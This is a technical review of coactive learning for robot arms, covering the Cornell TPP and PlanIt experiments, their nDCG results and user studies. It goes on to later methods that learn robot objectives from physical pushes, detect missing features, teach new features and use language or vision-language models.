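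A "bad" label shows where a trajectory goes wrong, unlike a re-ranking click. But it doesn't provide a better trajectory, so the preference perceptron can't update its weights, and the coactive guarantee doesn't apply. The label also doesn't show why the user objected. If a robot crosses a room with three people in it, the user may be objecting on behalf of any of them.

Jain and colleagues infer the missing reasons with expectation–maximisation. The program first estimates how likely each activity in the room is to explain each bad waypoint. It then refits a cost function for each activity, giving more weight to the waypoints that the activity probably explains, and repeats both steps. The cost functions have 30 parameters in total and describe where the robot is relative to the person and the object. For watching television, the program learned that the robot should cross nearer to the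 set than to the viewer.

The researchers then measured how often each method put a worse trajectory ahead of a better one in rooms it had not seen before.

| Method | Bedrooms | Living rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Random costs | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| TPP | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Hand-written rules about disturbing people | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| PlanIt, trained on the same type of room | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| PlanIt, trained on the other type of room | 0.27 | 0.17 |

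PlanIt made the fewest errors, but this is weak evidence that labels are better feedback than corrections, because TPP had trained on fewer rooms and used features designed for a moving arm. The hand-written rules also beat TPP here, although the hand-coded preferences in the checkout experiments did not. PlanIt's lead over the hand-written rules in bedrooms could be due to chance, since the standard errors were 0.03 to 0.06.

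The group also showed users videos of a robot handling a knife near a person. The program learned from the users' labels to point the knife away from people and to keep it especially far from their faces. TPP's features could not have expressed the preference about where the knife points, because they leave out the blade's direction.

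## Experiments on the Baxter and PR2 robots

Jain and colleagues tested TPP mainly on trajectories that experts had rated in advance. They then asked seven undergraduates to train the robots themselves.

### Tasks and ratings

The tests covered 16 checkout tasks on Baxter and 35 household tasks on the PR2, divided into three groups. Manipulation-centred tasks depend mostly on the carried object, such as pouring water, putting a pen in a holder or moving tomatoes. In environment-centred tasks, the surroundings also matter, such as when carrying eggs, or carrying water near a laptop. In human-centred tasks, a person is close to the arm while it carries a knife, hot coffee or a bowl of water. The researchers put other objects into every scene so that the robot could seldom use a straight path, and they judged only the motion after the robot had grasped its object.

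Of the 35 household tasks, 20 are manipulation-centred, 8 are environment-centred and 7 are human-centred. Five of the human-centred tasks involve something hot and only two involve something sharp, so the household results provide little evidence about knives.

Experts rated 1,300 checkout trajectories (about 81 per task) and 2,100 household trajectories (about 60 per task) from 1 to 5, according to their own preferences. TPP never received these ratings. In the offline tests, Jain and colleagues gave it only re-ranking feedback, always choosing the first trajectory on the list that was better than the top one.

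They don't say who decided which trajectory was better, but the expert's ratings are the obvious source. If the feedback came from those ratings, it was unusually clean. Assuming whole-number ratings, a better trajectory is rated at least one point higher, and the gap to the best can't exceed four points. Every correction therefore closes at least a quarter of the gap, so with the ratings as utilities, the feedback is strictly α-informative for α = 0.25. Slack would arise only because the score is a weighted sum of features, which is unlikely to reproduce the ratings exactly.

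A user simulated in this way never misjudges a trajectory or settles for one that is merely good enough. The same ratings would also provide both the feedback and the standard for judging the result. The offline tests then measure how quickly TPP learns one expert's ordering of the trajectories, but not how it copes with tired or careless people.

### How nDCG scores a ranking

The researchers measured the results by normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which comes from research on search engines. It adds up the ratings of the top k items and gives less weight to lower places:

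DCG@k = l₁/log₂2 + l₂/log₂3 + … + l_k/log₂(k+1)

Here lᵢ is the rating of the item in place i. The ratings in the first three places are therefore divided by 1, 1.58 and 2. nDCG@k is the sum divided by the highest sum any ordering could reach, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose a task has five candidate trajectories rated 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1, and the robot's top three are rated 2, 5 and 4, in that order. The robot's DCG@3 is 2 + 3.15 + 2 = 7.15. The best ordering starts with 5, 4 and 4 and has a DCG@3 of 9.52, so the robot's nDCG@3 is 7.15/9.52 = 0.75. Its nDCG@1 depends only on the first trajectory and is 2/5 = 0.40. Jain and colleagues recommend nDCG@1 for a robot that carries out its top choice unsupervised, such as one at a checkout, and nDCG@3 when a person is watching and can pick from the list.

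The lowest rating is 1, so neither measure can reach zero. If the best trajectory is rated 5, a robot that always picks one rated 1 has an nDCG@1 of 0.2. A score of 0.40 is then a quarter of the way from the worst choice to the best.

If the ratings are treated as utilities, 1 − nDCG@1 is the regret in a round (the utility lost) as a share of the best rating. Baxter averaged an nDCG@1 of 0.89 with TPP, so it lost an average of 11% of the best rating per round, or about half a point if the best trajectory was rated 5.

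### Results without earlier training

In the first comparison, the robot started every task from scratch. The table gives nDCG@1, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback. The geometric planner only avoids collisions, the manual planner follows hand-coded preferences, and MMP-online is an older learning method that received the same feedback as TPP.

| Tasks | Geometric | Manual | MMP-online | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
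| Baxter, manipulation-centred | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Baxter, environment-centred | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Baxter, human-centred | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| **Baxter, mean** | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| PR2, manipulation-centred | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| PR2, environment-centred | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| PR2, human-centred | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| **PR2, mean** | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

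TPP has the highest average in every group, even though the averages include its early rounds, when it had learned almost nothing. Its lead is largest at the checkout with a person nearby, where it scores 0.90 and the other three methods score between 0.31 and 0.33. If the best trajectory has a rating of 5, these scores correspond to ratings of 4.5 for TPP and about 1.6 for the others.

Its lowest average, 0.78, is on the human-centred household tasks. An average can hide trajectories with very low ratings, which matter most when the robot carries a knife or a hot drink. If the best rating is 5, a robot that always showed a trajectory rated 4 would average 0.80. A robot that showed a 5 in 72% of rounds and a 1 in the other 28% would average almost the same. Jain and colleagues don't report how often the top-ranked trajectory had a very low rating.

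TPP's mean nDCG@3 falls to 0.83 on Baxter and 0.78 on the PR2, and its human-centred household result falls to 0.66. This is probably because the feedback concerns only the top of the list. Once the best trajectory is ranked first, the user has nothing left to correct, and the robot gets no further information about which trajectories belong in second and third place.

The two planners are weak baselines. They receive no feedback, and according to Jain and colleagues each plans a single path, whereas TPP chooses among dozens of candidates. It would help to know how well a random choice among those candidates would do. If the ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5, a random choice would average about 0.6, which is higher than either planner's mean on either robot. So either most of the candidates were bad or the planners did worse than chance. TPP's means are well above 0.6.

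### What happens when every correction counts as optimal

The comparison with MMP-online is more informative, because both methods learned from the same kind of feedback. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced maximum margin planning (MMP) for outdoor mobile robots in *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006). An expert marks a route on an overhead map, and the program searches for weights that make a planner choose the same route. After training on example routes along roads, the planner also kept to the roads in a part of the map it hadn't been trained on. Training it on stealthier examples made its routes stealthier.

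The program requires the expert's trajectory y_E to outscore every other trajectory y by a margin:

w·φ(x,y_E) ≥ w·φ(x,y) + L(y,y_E)

The margin L grows with the difference between the two trajectories, so a very different route has to score much lower than a similar one. Many weight vectors may satisfy these conditions, and the program takes the shortest. It can also violate a condition at a penalty, which allows for some inconsistency in the examples.

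A robot that learns from corrections has no expert trajectory y_E, so Jain and colleagues let MMP-online treat each improved trajectory as the expert's. After every round, the program saves the newest correction and refits the weights to all the corrections collected so far. The margin is the distance between the feature vectors of the two trajectories being compared.

In the knife example, the three trajectories have the features (0.1, 0.9) for A, (0.5, 0.7) for B and (0.9, 0.3) for C, and the user likes C best and A least. The robot shows A and the user returns B. MMP-online stores only B and requires it to outscore A by at least 0.45 and C by at least 0.57, even though the user prefers C to B. The shortest weight vector that satisfies both conditions is (3.65, 5.06).

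| Trajectory | Hidden utility | Score with TPP | Score with MMP-online |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | −0.14 | 4.92 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.06 | 5.37 |
| C | 1.05 | 0.30 | 4.80 |

MMP-online now ranks C last, although the user's correction contained no information about C. TPP, after the same correction, ranks it first.

In the next round, MMP-online shows B and the user returns C. C must now outscore B by 0.57, but the stored example still requires B to outscore C by 0.57. No weights can satisfy both requirements, and the two violations always add up to at least 1.13. The user's preferences for B over A and C over B are consistent with the hidden weights. The contradiction arises only because MMP-online treats B as the best trajectory of all, when the user indicated only that it was better than A.

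When a user improves a trajectory in small steps, each new example contradicts the one before it. Jain and colleagues attribute MMP-online's poor results to this. Ratliff and colleagues had described an online version of MMP in which the planner proposes a path and then observes either the correct path or corrections to its own. Their basic regret bound assumes that a single choice of weights can satisfy all the margins, but in the knife example no choice does after two corrections.

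MMP-online did well in one group, the manipulation-centred household tasks, where it scored 0.83. These tasks seem easy, since TPP scored at least 0.89 on them with any single group of motion features. They make up more than half of the household tasks, but the means in the table give each group equal weight. Counting every household task equally would narrow the gap but leave it large, raising MMP-online from 0.54 to 0.64 and TPP from 0.85 to 0.88.

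Jain and colleagues tried to be generous to the older method, MMP-online, by choosing in hindsight a setting for the violation penalty that suited it. The comparison is a fair test of whether a learner can safely treat improvements as optimal, and the result is clearly that it can't. But MMP was designed for expert demonstrations, and the experiment doesn't show how TPP would compare with MMP when MMP gets them.

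The robot experiments also don't show that the perceptron makes the best use of corrections. MMP-online discards the robot's proposal, so it can't use the fact that the user preferred one particular trajectory to another. The ranking SVM that Shivaswamy and Joachims had tested on web search keeps these pairs. The robot experiments don't include such a baseline, so they can't separate any benefit of the perceptron itself from the benefit of learning from comparisons.

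### New objects and new surroundings

A household robot that needed 20 corrections for every new cup would be tiresome to use, so Jain and colleagues tested whether TPP could apply what it had learned on some tasks to similar ones it had not seen. In one condition, only the carried object changed, for example from a bowl to a cup or from an egg carton to tomatoes. In another, the object stayed the same but the researchers rearranged the scene or moved the starting point. In the hardest condition, they changed the object as well as the scene or starting point.

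Pre-training gave both robots a higher starting nDCG@3 in all three conditions. With further corrections, the pre-trained and untrained versions both kept improving and eventually did equally well, so pre-training only saved the user some corrections at the start.

The new task was harder when both the object and the surroundings changed than when only one did. In the household tests, Jain and colleagues also found that new surroundings were harder to adjust to than a new object. Earlier training on household tasks helped MMP-online little, and the algorithm started at about the same level with or without that training.

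These results concern transfer between similar tasks. A robot that has learned to carry a bowl of water does better with a cup, but the experiments don't test whether learning to pour helps a robot handle knives.

The researchers also compared TPP with Oracle-svm, a ranker trained directly on the expert's ratings. It learns from the ratings for related tasks, ranks the trajectories of the new task once, and receives no feedback afterwards. A real user could hardly supply such ratings, since they would have to grade dozens of trajectories for every task. Oracle-svm started ahead of every other method, including pre-trained TPP. Jain and colleagues report that TPP overtook it after fewer than five corrections in the tests on new objects and surroundings, and the later article gives an average of five.

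Jain and colleagues describe the supervised ranker, Oracle-svm, as an upper bound on how well a method can generalise to new tasks. TPP can outperform it because TPP learns from corrections on the new task, while Oracle-svm has only the ratings of old tasks. In effect, about five corrections on the new task were as useful as thorough ratings of related tasks.

They also suggest that learning from demonstration is a special case of Oracle-svm, in which the expert shows the best trajectory instead of rating all of them. That may hold for demonstrations on earlier tasks. But a person can also demonstrate the new task, which would give the robot information that Oracle-svm never received. Overtaking Oracle-svm therefore does not prove that five corrections work better than one demonstration in the same kitchen.

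### Students as teachers

The paper submitted to NIPS in 2013 included a study with only two users, both on the PR2. One reviewer objected that the study "lacks a hypothesis and is of limited significance with N = 2". The reviewer also wanted a better explanation of nDCG and asked how long the training took. Jain and colleagues replied that the study was meant to show that people can give this kind of feedback on such complex arms at all, and that they had since run a larger study on Baxter with similar results.

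In that study, five students with no connection to the project each trained Baxter on ten checkout tasks. They re-ranked trajectories in a simulator, corrected waypoints on the robot in zero-G mode, and continued until they were satisfied with the top-ranked trajectory. The table gives each student's averages per task, followed by the ratings from 1 to 5 the student gave the final trajectories.

| Student | Re-rankings | Zero-G corrections | Minutes | Rating of own results | Rating of others' results |
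|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

On average, a task took about three re-rankings, two zero-G corrections and 5.5 minutes, or roughly a minute per correction. Student 1 had the strictest preferences and some early trouble with the system, while the other four averaged five minutes. Jain and colleagues think the time could be reduced if users saw the top trajectories side by side instead of one after another.

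The two PR2 users needed a similar number of corrections, 2.7 re-rankings and 2.1 waypoint corrections per task. Both already knew the simulation software in which they moved the waypoints. The researchers give no training times for the PR2.

Since the students re-ranked more often than they moved the arm, Jain and colleagues conjecture that re-ranking is easier. The counts alone don't show this, because users would also need to re-rank more often if each re-ranking taught the robot less than a corrected waypoint. The researchers didn't time the two kinds of feedback separately. Users moved waypoints more often in the harder tasks, where a precise correction is most useful. Jain and colleagues told a reviewer that an expert had informally ordered the tasks by difficulty.

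The students rated the trajectories higher as training went on. The trajectories overtook those of Oracle-svm, the supervised ranker, after about five corrections, as in the offline tests. But a student gave only about five corrections in total, so on a typical task the robot passed Oracle-svm only around the time the student stopped.

The students' final ratings average 3.8 out of 5, but they cover only the tasks on which the students had just trained the robot. A much simpler system might have done about as well on these tasks by letting the user pick the best trajectory from the list and adjust a waypoint by hand, then replaying the result without learning any weights. No student trained the robot on one task and then judged its first attempt at another. The evidence that TPP learns something more general comes from the offline transfer tests, where the feedback was probably simulated.

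### Did the students want different things?

If everyone wanted the same trajectories, an engineer could train one robot and copy its weights to all the others. Jain and colleagues looked for differences in preference by comparing the students' ratings of their own results with their ratings of other students' results. They report an average difference of 0.6 on Baxter and conclude that preferences varied, "but only marginally".

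The figure of 0.6 is the average size of the gap between students' ratings of their own results and of others' results, ignoring its direction. The five gaps, own rating minus others', are −0.2, 0.7, 1.2, −0.7 and 0.2, so students 1 and 4 rated the others' results higher than their own. With the signs included, the average is 0.24.

Whether the gap is positive or negative matters for the conclusion. A student with unusual tastes should prefer the robot they trained themselves, which would give a positive gap. A negative gap might mean that the student stopped too early or was less skilled at correcting the robot. It doesn't show that the student wanted something different from the others, yet it raises the average of 0.6 just as much as a positive gap does.

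Even if all five students had identical tastes, chance would produce an average gap of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, because the ratings vary this much and each student had only ten tasks. The exact figure depends on how many of the others' trajectories each student rated. Student 3's gap of 1.2 is hard to explain by chance, so at least one person probably had distinct preferences.

Students 4 and 5 also gave low ratings to the trajectories from Oracle-svm. Jain and colleagues see this as a possible mismatch between these students and the expert whose ratings trained the ranker. If they are right, the offline results are limited too, because an nDCG@1 of 0.89 reflects the expert's ratings, and two of the five students might have scored the same robot lower.

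On the PR2, one user rated their own results 3.5 and the other user's 3.6, while the second user rated both sets 4.1. Neither knew who had trained the trajectory they were rating. Jain and colleagues first took the similar ratings as a sign that the two users had similar utility functions. In the later article, they say the sample is too small to conclude how preferences vary.

### Less effort than what?

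The results support the modest claim that a few undergraduates new to the system could spend about five minutes per task and get a seven-jointed arm to move in a way they found acceptable. Jain and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge its limited size.

"Coactive learning: teaching robot arms from improved trajectories" also argues that corrections are easier to give than demonstrations, but the study doesn't test this directly because nobody taught the robot by full demonstration. The comparison would have been easy to arrange on Baxter, because the students already held its wrist to make zero-G corrections and could have guided the arm through the whole motion in the same mode. A second group could have done this for the same ten tasks, and everyone could then have rated both sets of trajectories without knowing which method produced them.

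It isn't obvious how this would have turned out. One demonstration of a short checkout motion might well take less than 5.5 minutes, even including the practice that many of the students in Akgun and colleagues' study needed. Corrections could still produce a better final motion, or require less teaching when the object or the room changes, but measuring that would mean giving both groups new tasks after training.

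## Corrections that the robot's features cannot explain

The regret proof assumes that the user's utility is a weighted sum of features the robot can compute. Users rarely know what those features are, and they sometimes correct the robot for a reason that none of the features represents.

### A cup and a sleeping child

Suppose a robot carries a cup of hot tea across a table, past a child asleep on a low sofa. The robot scores a trajectory by two features, its height above the table and its length, and both weights are zero. The user sees that the cup will pass close to the child and moves the cup away, incidentally lowering it a little.

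| | Height (m) | Length (m) | Distance from child (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's proposal | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| User's correction | 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The user cares only about the distance from the child, so the correction is a large improvement. But the preference perceptron uses only the first two columns. It lowers the weight on height by 0.15 and raises the weight on length by 0.1, so the robot now gives a better score to carrying cups lower and by a longer route.

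The next evening, the robot has to choose between two paths that are both 1.0 m long. The first is 0.40 m above the table and 0.6 m from the child, and it scores 0.04. The second is 0.20 m above the table and 0.2 m from the child, and it scores 0.07. The robot takes the second path because it scores higher, so the user's correction, though good, made the next trajectory worse.

If the user had kept the height and length exactly the same, the weights would not have changed. This would not have harmed other tasks, but the user would have had to repeat the correction every evening.

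The regret theorem does not reveal either problem, because its bound includes the misfit as slack. A utility built only from height and length assigns the same value to two trajectories that match in both, even if one passes over the child. Regret measured with this utility can therefore fall to zero while the robot keeps moving the cup over the child.

A longer list of features makes such cases rarer, but even the Cornell list left out which way a blade points.

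### Pushes as evidence about the objective

The Cornell users corrected trajectories that the robot had proposed in advance. People also correct an arm by pushing it while it is moving. The usual controller treats the push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. If the arm is carrying a mug too high, the person has to hold it down until the motion ends.

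Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argue that people usually push a robot on purpose, so a push is evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. Their robot responds in three steps:

1. It bends its planned trajectory in the direction of the push, spreading the change smoothly over the neighbouring waypoints. It takes the result as the trajectory the person wants.
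2. It adds η times the difference in features between the bent and the planned trajectory to its weights, where η is a step size.
3. It plans a new trajectory with the new weights and continues the task.

The researchers derive this update from a probabilistic model, which assumes that people are more likely to cause a change the better it serves their own objective and the less effort it takes. With some approximations, the rule in step 2 gives the most probable weights based on all the pushes so far. Bajcsy and colleagues note that this would be coactive learning if the push had changed only one waypoint. The update is closer to coactive learning than this suggests, because the preference perceptron accepts any improved output, including one that differs at many waypoints.

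The main difference is that the robot has to guess the improved trajectory from a force, because the user never returns one. A bad guess adds slack. The weights also start from an earlier estimate w₀ instead of zero, so the step size now matters. The coactive proof still works with this change, and a wrong starting estimate adds at most 2‖w₀‖‖w*‖/(ηαT) to the regret bound. This term shrinks faster than the rest of the bound as T grows.

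Pushes fit the proof better than Baxter's zero-G corrections in one respect. The pushed robot finds its trajectory by optimising the score, whereas Baxter ranks random samples. A user who bends an optimised trajectory slightly is therefore unlikely to produce one that already scores higher under the robot's current weights.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, report two user studies with a seven-jointed arm. In one, ten people corrected a robot that tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. Each motion lasted 15 seconds. When the robot learned from their pushes, the participants needed significantly less force and less time than with the usual controller, and the motions came closer to the intended ones. They rated how well the robot understood them at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the usual controller. They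 didn't find the learning robot more predictable, and one said that with a hard push "it would seem to fall into another mode".

The usual controller can't learn, so this comparison doesn't show that the update is better than other ways of learning from pushes. The researchers also chose the desired motions themselves and gave the robot exactly the feature it needed for each task.

The other study dealt with accidental changes. Someone who pushes a cup down towards the table can easily tilt it too. Losey and colleagues tried a rule that updates only the feature that changed the most, and tested it against the ordinary update with 12 participants. When the robot had both the height and the tilt wrong, the new rule led to better final weights. When only the height was wrong, the rule protected the tilt weight from accidental changes, but the robot learned the height weight less accurately.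 In both tasks, the rule produced fewer updates in the wrong direction, although the participants didn't push any less.

This rule would not help with the sleeping child. Height changed by 0.15 and length by 0.1, so the robot would update the weight on height alone and still choose the path close to the child. The rule assumes that the person meant to change one of the features the robot already has.

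### One theory for many kinds of correction

Clicks, moved waypoints and pushes all lead to nearly the same update, so perhaps a single theory could cover them. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) proposes a "meta-algorithm" to do this. The designer turns each piece of feedback into a pseudo-loss, which scores every possible action by how badly it fits the feedback. If the teacher shows the right action, for example, that action gets 0 and all the others get 100. If the teacher says nothing, there is no loss. A standard online learning algorithm then adjusts the weights to keep a convex upper bound on these losses low.

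Schmittle and colleagues prove that the total loss by the teacher's own standard grows no faster than √T/α. They assume a version of the α-informative condition, in which the action that fits the feedback best closes at least a fraction α of the gap to the teacher's favourite. They also assume that the pseudo-loss rises at least as steeply as the true loss, and that some fixed set of weights fits almost all of the feedback. The example of the sleeping child violates this last assumption, because no weights on height and length will keep the cup away from the sofa.

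Coactive learning fits into this framework only partly. If the user's output gets a pseudo-loss of 0 and every other output gets 1, the meta-algorithm produces exactly the preference perceptron's coactive update. But the assumption about fit fails for this loss as well, and the general bound on the total then grows in proportion to T, so it does not guarantee that the average shrinks. Schmittle and colleagues call this bound vacuous and use Shivaswamy and Joachims's original coactive proof to recover the √T rate.

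In the experiments, a simulated model car drove through three homes, choosing among 64 short paths at each step. Programmed teachers gave it feedback meant to make it avoid doors, stairs or chairs. Showing the car the desired path always took the fewest corrections. Having the teacher choose between two paths worked better than hints such as "avoid doors" in some homes and worse in others, which supports the case for accepting several kinds of feedback.

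The researchers also varied how large an error had to be before the teacher reacted. Teachers who overlooked more errors gave fewer corrections, and their cars learned to drive less well. With the most tolerant teachers, the car followed its route but ignored the stairs and chairs. A user who accepts a good-enough trajectory creates the same problem. The study did not test missing features, because each teacher's preferences were a weighted sum of the car's own features.

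### Detecting a push that no feature explains

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) starts from a failure similar to the one with the child. A woman pushes a robot arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for its distance from people. It detects that the push also brought the arm closer to the table, so it carries things lower from then on.

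Their remedy is to look at the person's effort. For each feature it knows, the robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed the feature by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than that, they were probably trying to do something else. The measure is

β̂ = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

where u is the actual push, u* is the smallest sufficient one and k is the number of joints. Suppose the user moves the cup away from the child with a push of size 10, mostly sideways, and a push of size 3 straight down would have lowered it just as much. For a seven-jointed arm, β̂ is then 7/182, or about 0.04. If the user had really wanted the cup lower and pushed almost straight down with a size of 3.5, β̂ would be about 1.1.

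To find out which values of β̂ are typical, the researchers told 12 people which feature to correct and recorded their pushes. They calculated β̂ both with that feature in the robot's feature set and with it left out. From these data, the robot can convert each new β̂ into a probability that the push concerned one of its features. It scales the update by this probability, from the ordinary update at 1 to no change in the weights at 0.

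Another 12 people tested the method by correcting a cup's height or angle. In half of the tasks, the researchers had removed the relevant feature from the robot. In these tasks, the scaled update kept the motion significantly closer to the one participants were asked to produce, and participants noticed less unintended learning. When the robot did have the feature, the two methods performed about equally well, so scaling the update did little harm. However, the recorded pushes came from the same kind of arm and covered the same features as the test, so pushes in someone's kitchen might be harder to classify.

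A robot using this method would no longer learn the wrong lesson from the correction near the child, but it wouldn't learn the right one either, so it would pass the child again the next evening.

The method can also assign high confidence to a wrong explanation. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended it to whole demonstrations. They asked 12 people to guide an arm holding a cup of coffee while keeping it away from their bodies. The robot could consider only the efficiency of the path and the distances to the table and to a laptop. From one starting position, none of these explained the demonstrations, and the robot's confidence was rightly low. From another, some people's paths also happened to avoid the laptop. Given one of these demonstrations, the robot was highly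 confident that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Its confidence dropped when it also considered demonstrations in which people had ignored the laptop.

The opposite error occurred when participants had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot did have a feature for this, which added up the cup's distance to the table over the whole motion. The best motion by that measure lowers the cup to the table immediately and keeps it there, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration of this kind was therefore only weak evidence for the right feature, and the robot needed all 12 to infer the objective clearly.

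Bobu and colleagues expect false confidence to become more common as robots can represent more objectives. This matters for the Cornell score, which has 219 weights with the six example attributes, because almost any push will change some of its features in a way that looks deliberate. Adding features therefore leaves fewer gaps in what the robot can represent, but makes the remaining ones harder to detect. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, November 2026) still listed among the field's challenges the need for an agent to recognise when it cannot represent what a person is trying to teach.

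### Teaching the missing feature

Once a robot has detected that a feature is missing, it can ask the person to teach it the feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduced the feature trace as a form of input for this. The person guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. In the example with the child, the person would hold an empty cup near the sofa and move it away until the distance felt comfortable, then repeat in other directions and at other heights.

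The feature's value keeps falling along a trace, so every pair of points on the trace gives a comparison, and the robot doesn't need the exact values. A trace of 39 points, the average in the experiments, gives 741 comparisons. Ten such traces give about 7,500, including comparisons that treat all the starting points as alike, and all the end points too. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons. The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, goes back to the push that its existing features couldn't explain, and updates its weights.

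The alternative is to collect demonstrations of the task and have a neural network learn the whole objective from them. The researchers compared the two approaches on a real arm in three tasks, each with one unknown feature. Traces led to a more accurate objective with every amount of data tested, even though each demonstration contained more points than a trace. This is probably because users deliberately include bad positions in a trace and isolate one concern, while a demonstration stays near good trajectories and mixes all their concerns together.

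The researchers supplied the traces and demonstrations for that test. They then had 12 other people teach three features in a simulator by dragging the arm with a cursor, because the pandemic ruled out work with the real robot. These features were far better than an untrained network's and not significantly worse than the experts'. But the researchers had told the participants which features to teach. A parent who moves a cup away from a sleeping child may not have thought about whether the worry is spilt tea or the noise of the motors. Bobu and colleagues also concede that people might not know how to trace something as abstract as comfort.

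The network can learn only from what the robot already measures. In these experiments, its input included the positions of the robot's joints and of the objects in the scene, so it could learn a feature such as distance from a laptop. It could not learn to avoid a child that the robot's sensors had missed, however many traces it received. The researchers also still had to choose some of the input by hand. The network picked up spurious correlations when it received both positions and orientations, so they gave it only one of the two for each feature.

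*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to robots that start without any useful features. The person teaches each feature separately before showing the robot how to combine them. A coactive learner could then keep adjusting the weights of these features from ordinary corrections, as it would with any others.

### Explaining a correction in words

A push is much less ambiguous when the person also explains it, as when a parent says "keep that away from the baby." *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that uses a language model to edit a robot's list of features after such remarks. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add a feature for the distance to the laptop, broaden it to cover all electronics, and remove a feature for a bowl that no longer matters.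 The language model also writes the code that calculates each new feature.

The broadening step serves the same purpose as the object attributes in the Cornell score, where a correction near a laptop also made the robot careful around a phone. Tests on a simulated grid scored behaviour from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). An older method that could only add features scored 1.00 when the robot needed only a new feature, but 0.59 when the robot had the right feature and needed to apply it more broadly. FLEX scored higher overall than methods restricted to one kind of edit.

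The remarks determine only *which* features matter. FLEX still learns the weights from demonstrations, on the grounds that language is good for naming a concern but motion is better for showing how strong it is. That division seems sensible, and corrections could replace the demonstrations. Removing features looks riskier. A remark about a laptop is no evidence that the robot can stop tracking a child, so a wrong edit could leave the robot without a feature it needs, which is the problem the system is meant to fix.

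Many recent robots have no list of features to edit. They run vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. When such a robot is about to fail, a person can briefly take over, and the usual methods then retrain the network to copy what the person did. According to *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), this retraining can take tens to hundreds of interactions, and the robot may still not apply the lesson to new situations.

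Bahety and colleagues instead ask why the person intervened. The person corrects the motion and explains what was wrong, for example by saying that the mug should stay upright while the robot places it on a plate. A vision-language model proposes an explanation as a small program. One part of the program, the gate, determines when the correction applies, and another measures how badly a motion violates it. The system checks each proposal against all the recorded corrections of the same kind. The network stays unchanged. It generates several candidate movements, and the program picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

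This is close to how the Cornell system ranked its planner's candidates, except that the program's features did not exist before the person intervened. With five to eight corrections per task, the robots completed 61.0% of their real-world tasks on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The corrections also carried over to new objects and scenes.

*BEE* (2026) observes that people correct a robot consistently in some directions of movement and variably in others. Its robot follows the corrections closely where they agree and has more freedom where they don't. If a parent moved the cup away from the child five times at five different heights, the variation would suggest that height didn't matter, which a single correction couldn't show. Pushes are harder to use with vision-language-action models because, as *TATIC* (2026) points out, current ones rarely take force as an input.

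### What general knowledge leaves to the user

A robot with a pretrained model may not need a correction to avoid carrying hot tea over a child. Brunke and colleagues' system kept water away from a laptop without one. The model's knowledge replaces much of the Cornell researchers' manual work, and users don't have to teach the robot what almost everyone would want.

The robot can't infer from general knowledge how strong a particular person's preferences are. One parent may want the cup at least a metre from the sofa, while another may accept 30 cm if the tea arrives hot. The robot also can't infer why a person made a correction. If the parent was worried about spilling, the robot may carry an empty cup close to the sofa, but if the parent was worried about noise, it should keep its distance and also move slowly.

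In Bahety and colleagues' system, a vision-language model decides what to measure, and the user's interventions determine how large a violation the robot tolerates. The system sets this threshold at the lowest violation it recorded just before any intervention, so that it would have reacted to every one of them. A single nervous intervention can therefore make the robot more cautious than the user would normally want. In a coactive learner, later corrections in the other direction would pull the weights back.

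### Preferences and safety limits

A safety limit should hold in every motion, but a weighted sum treats it like a preference, which can be traded against other preferences. With a weight of 3 on the gap between blade and person and −1 on path length, the robot will bring the knife 0.1 m closer whenever this saves more than 0.3 m of travel. A larger weight on the gap makes the robot accept longer detours to keep the knife away, but it can still bring the knife closer if the detour is long enough.

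Average regret has the same weakness. In the knife example, the perceptron's bound for 10,000 rounds allowed about 700 of the worst trajectories. Counting an injury as a much larger loss doesn't help, because the bound rises in the same proportion. The newest bound from inverse optimisation stays constant over time, but for a score with 219 weights it still allows about 96 of the worst possible motions, even with perfect feedback. A real robot would probably do far better, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

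Previewing early proposals in a simulator, as the Cornell users did, reduces the danger without reducing the regret. A bad proposal on a screen takes up some of the user's time and attention, whereas a bad motion could injure someone. Robots that learn from pushes lack this protection because they have to start the wrong motion beside a person before anyone can correct it. Their safety depends on a compliant arm and on the person reacting in time.

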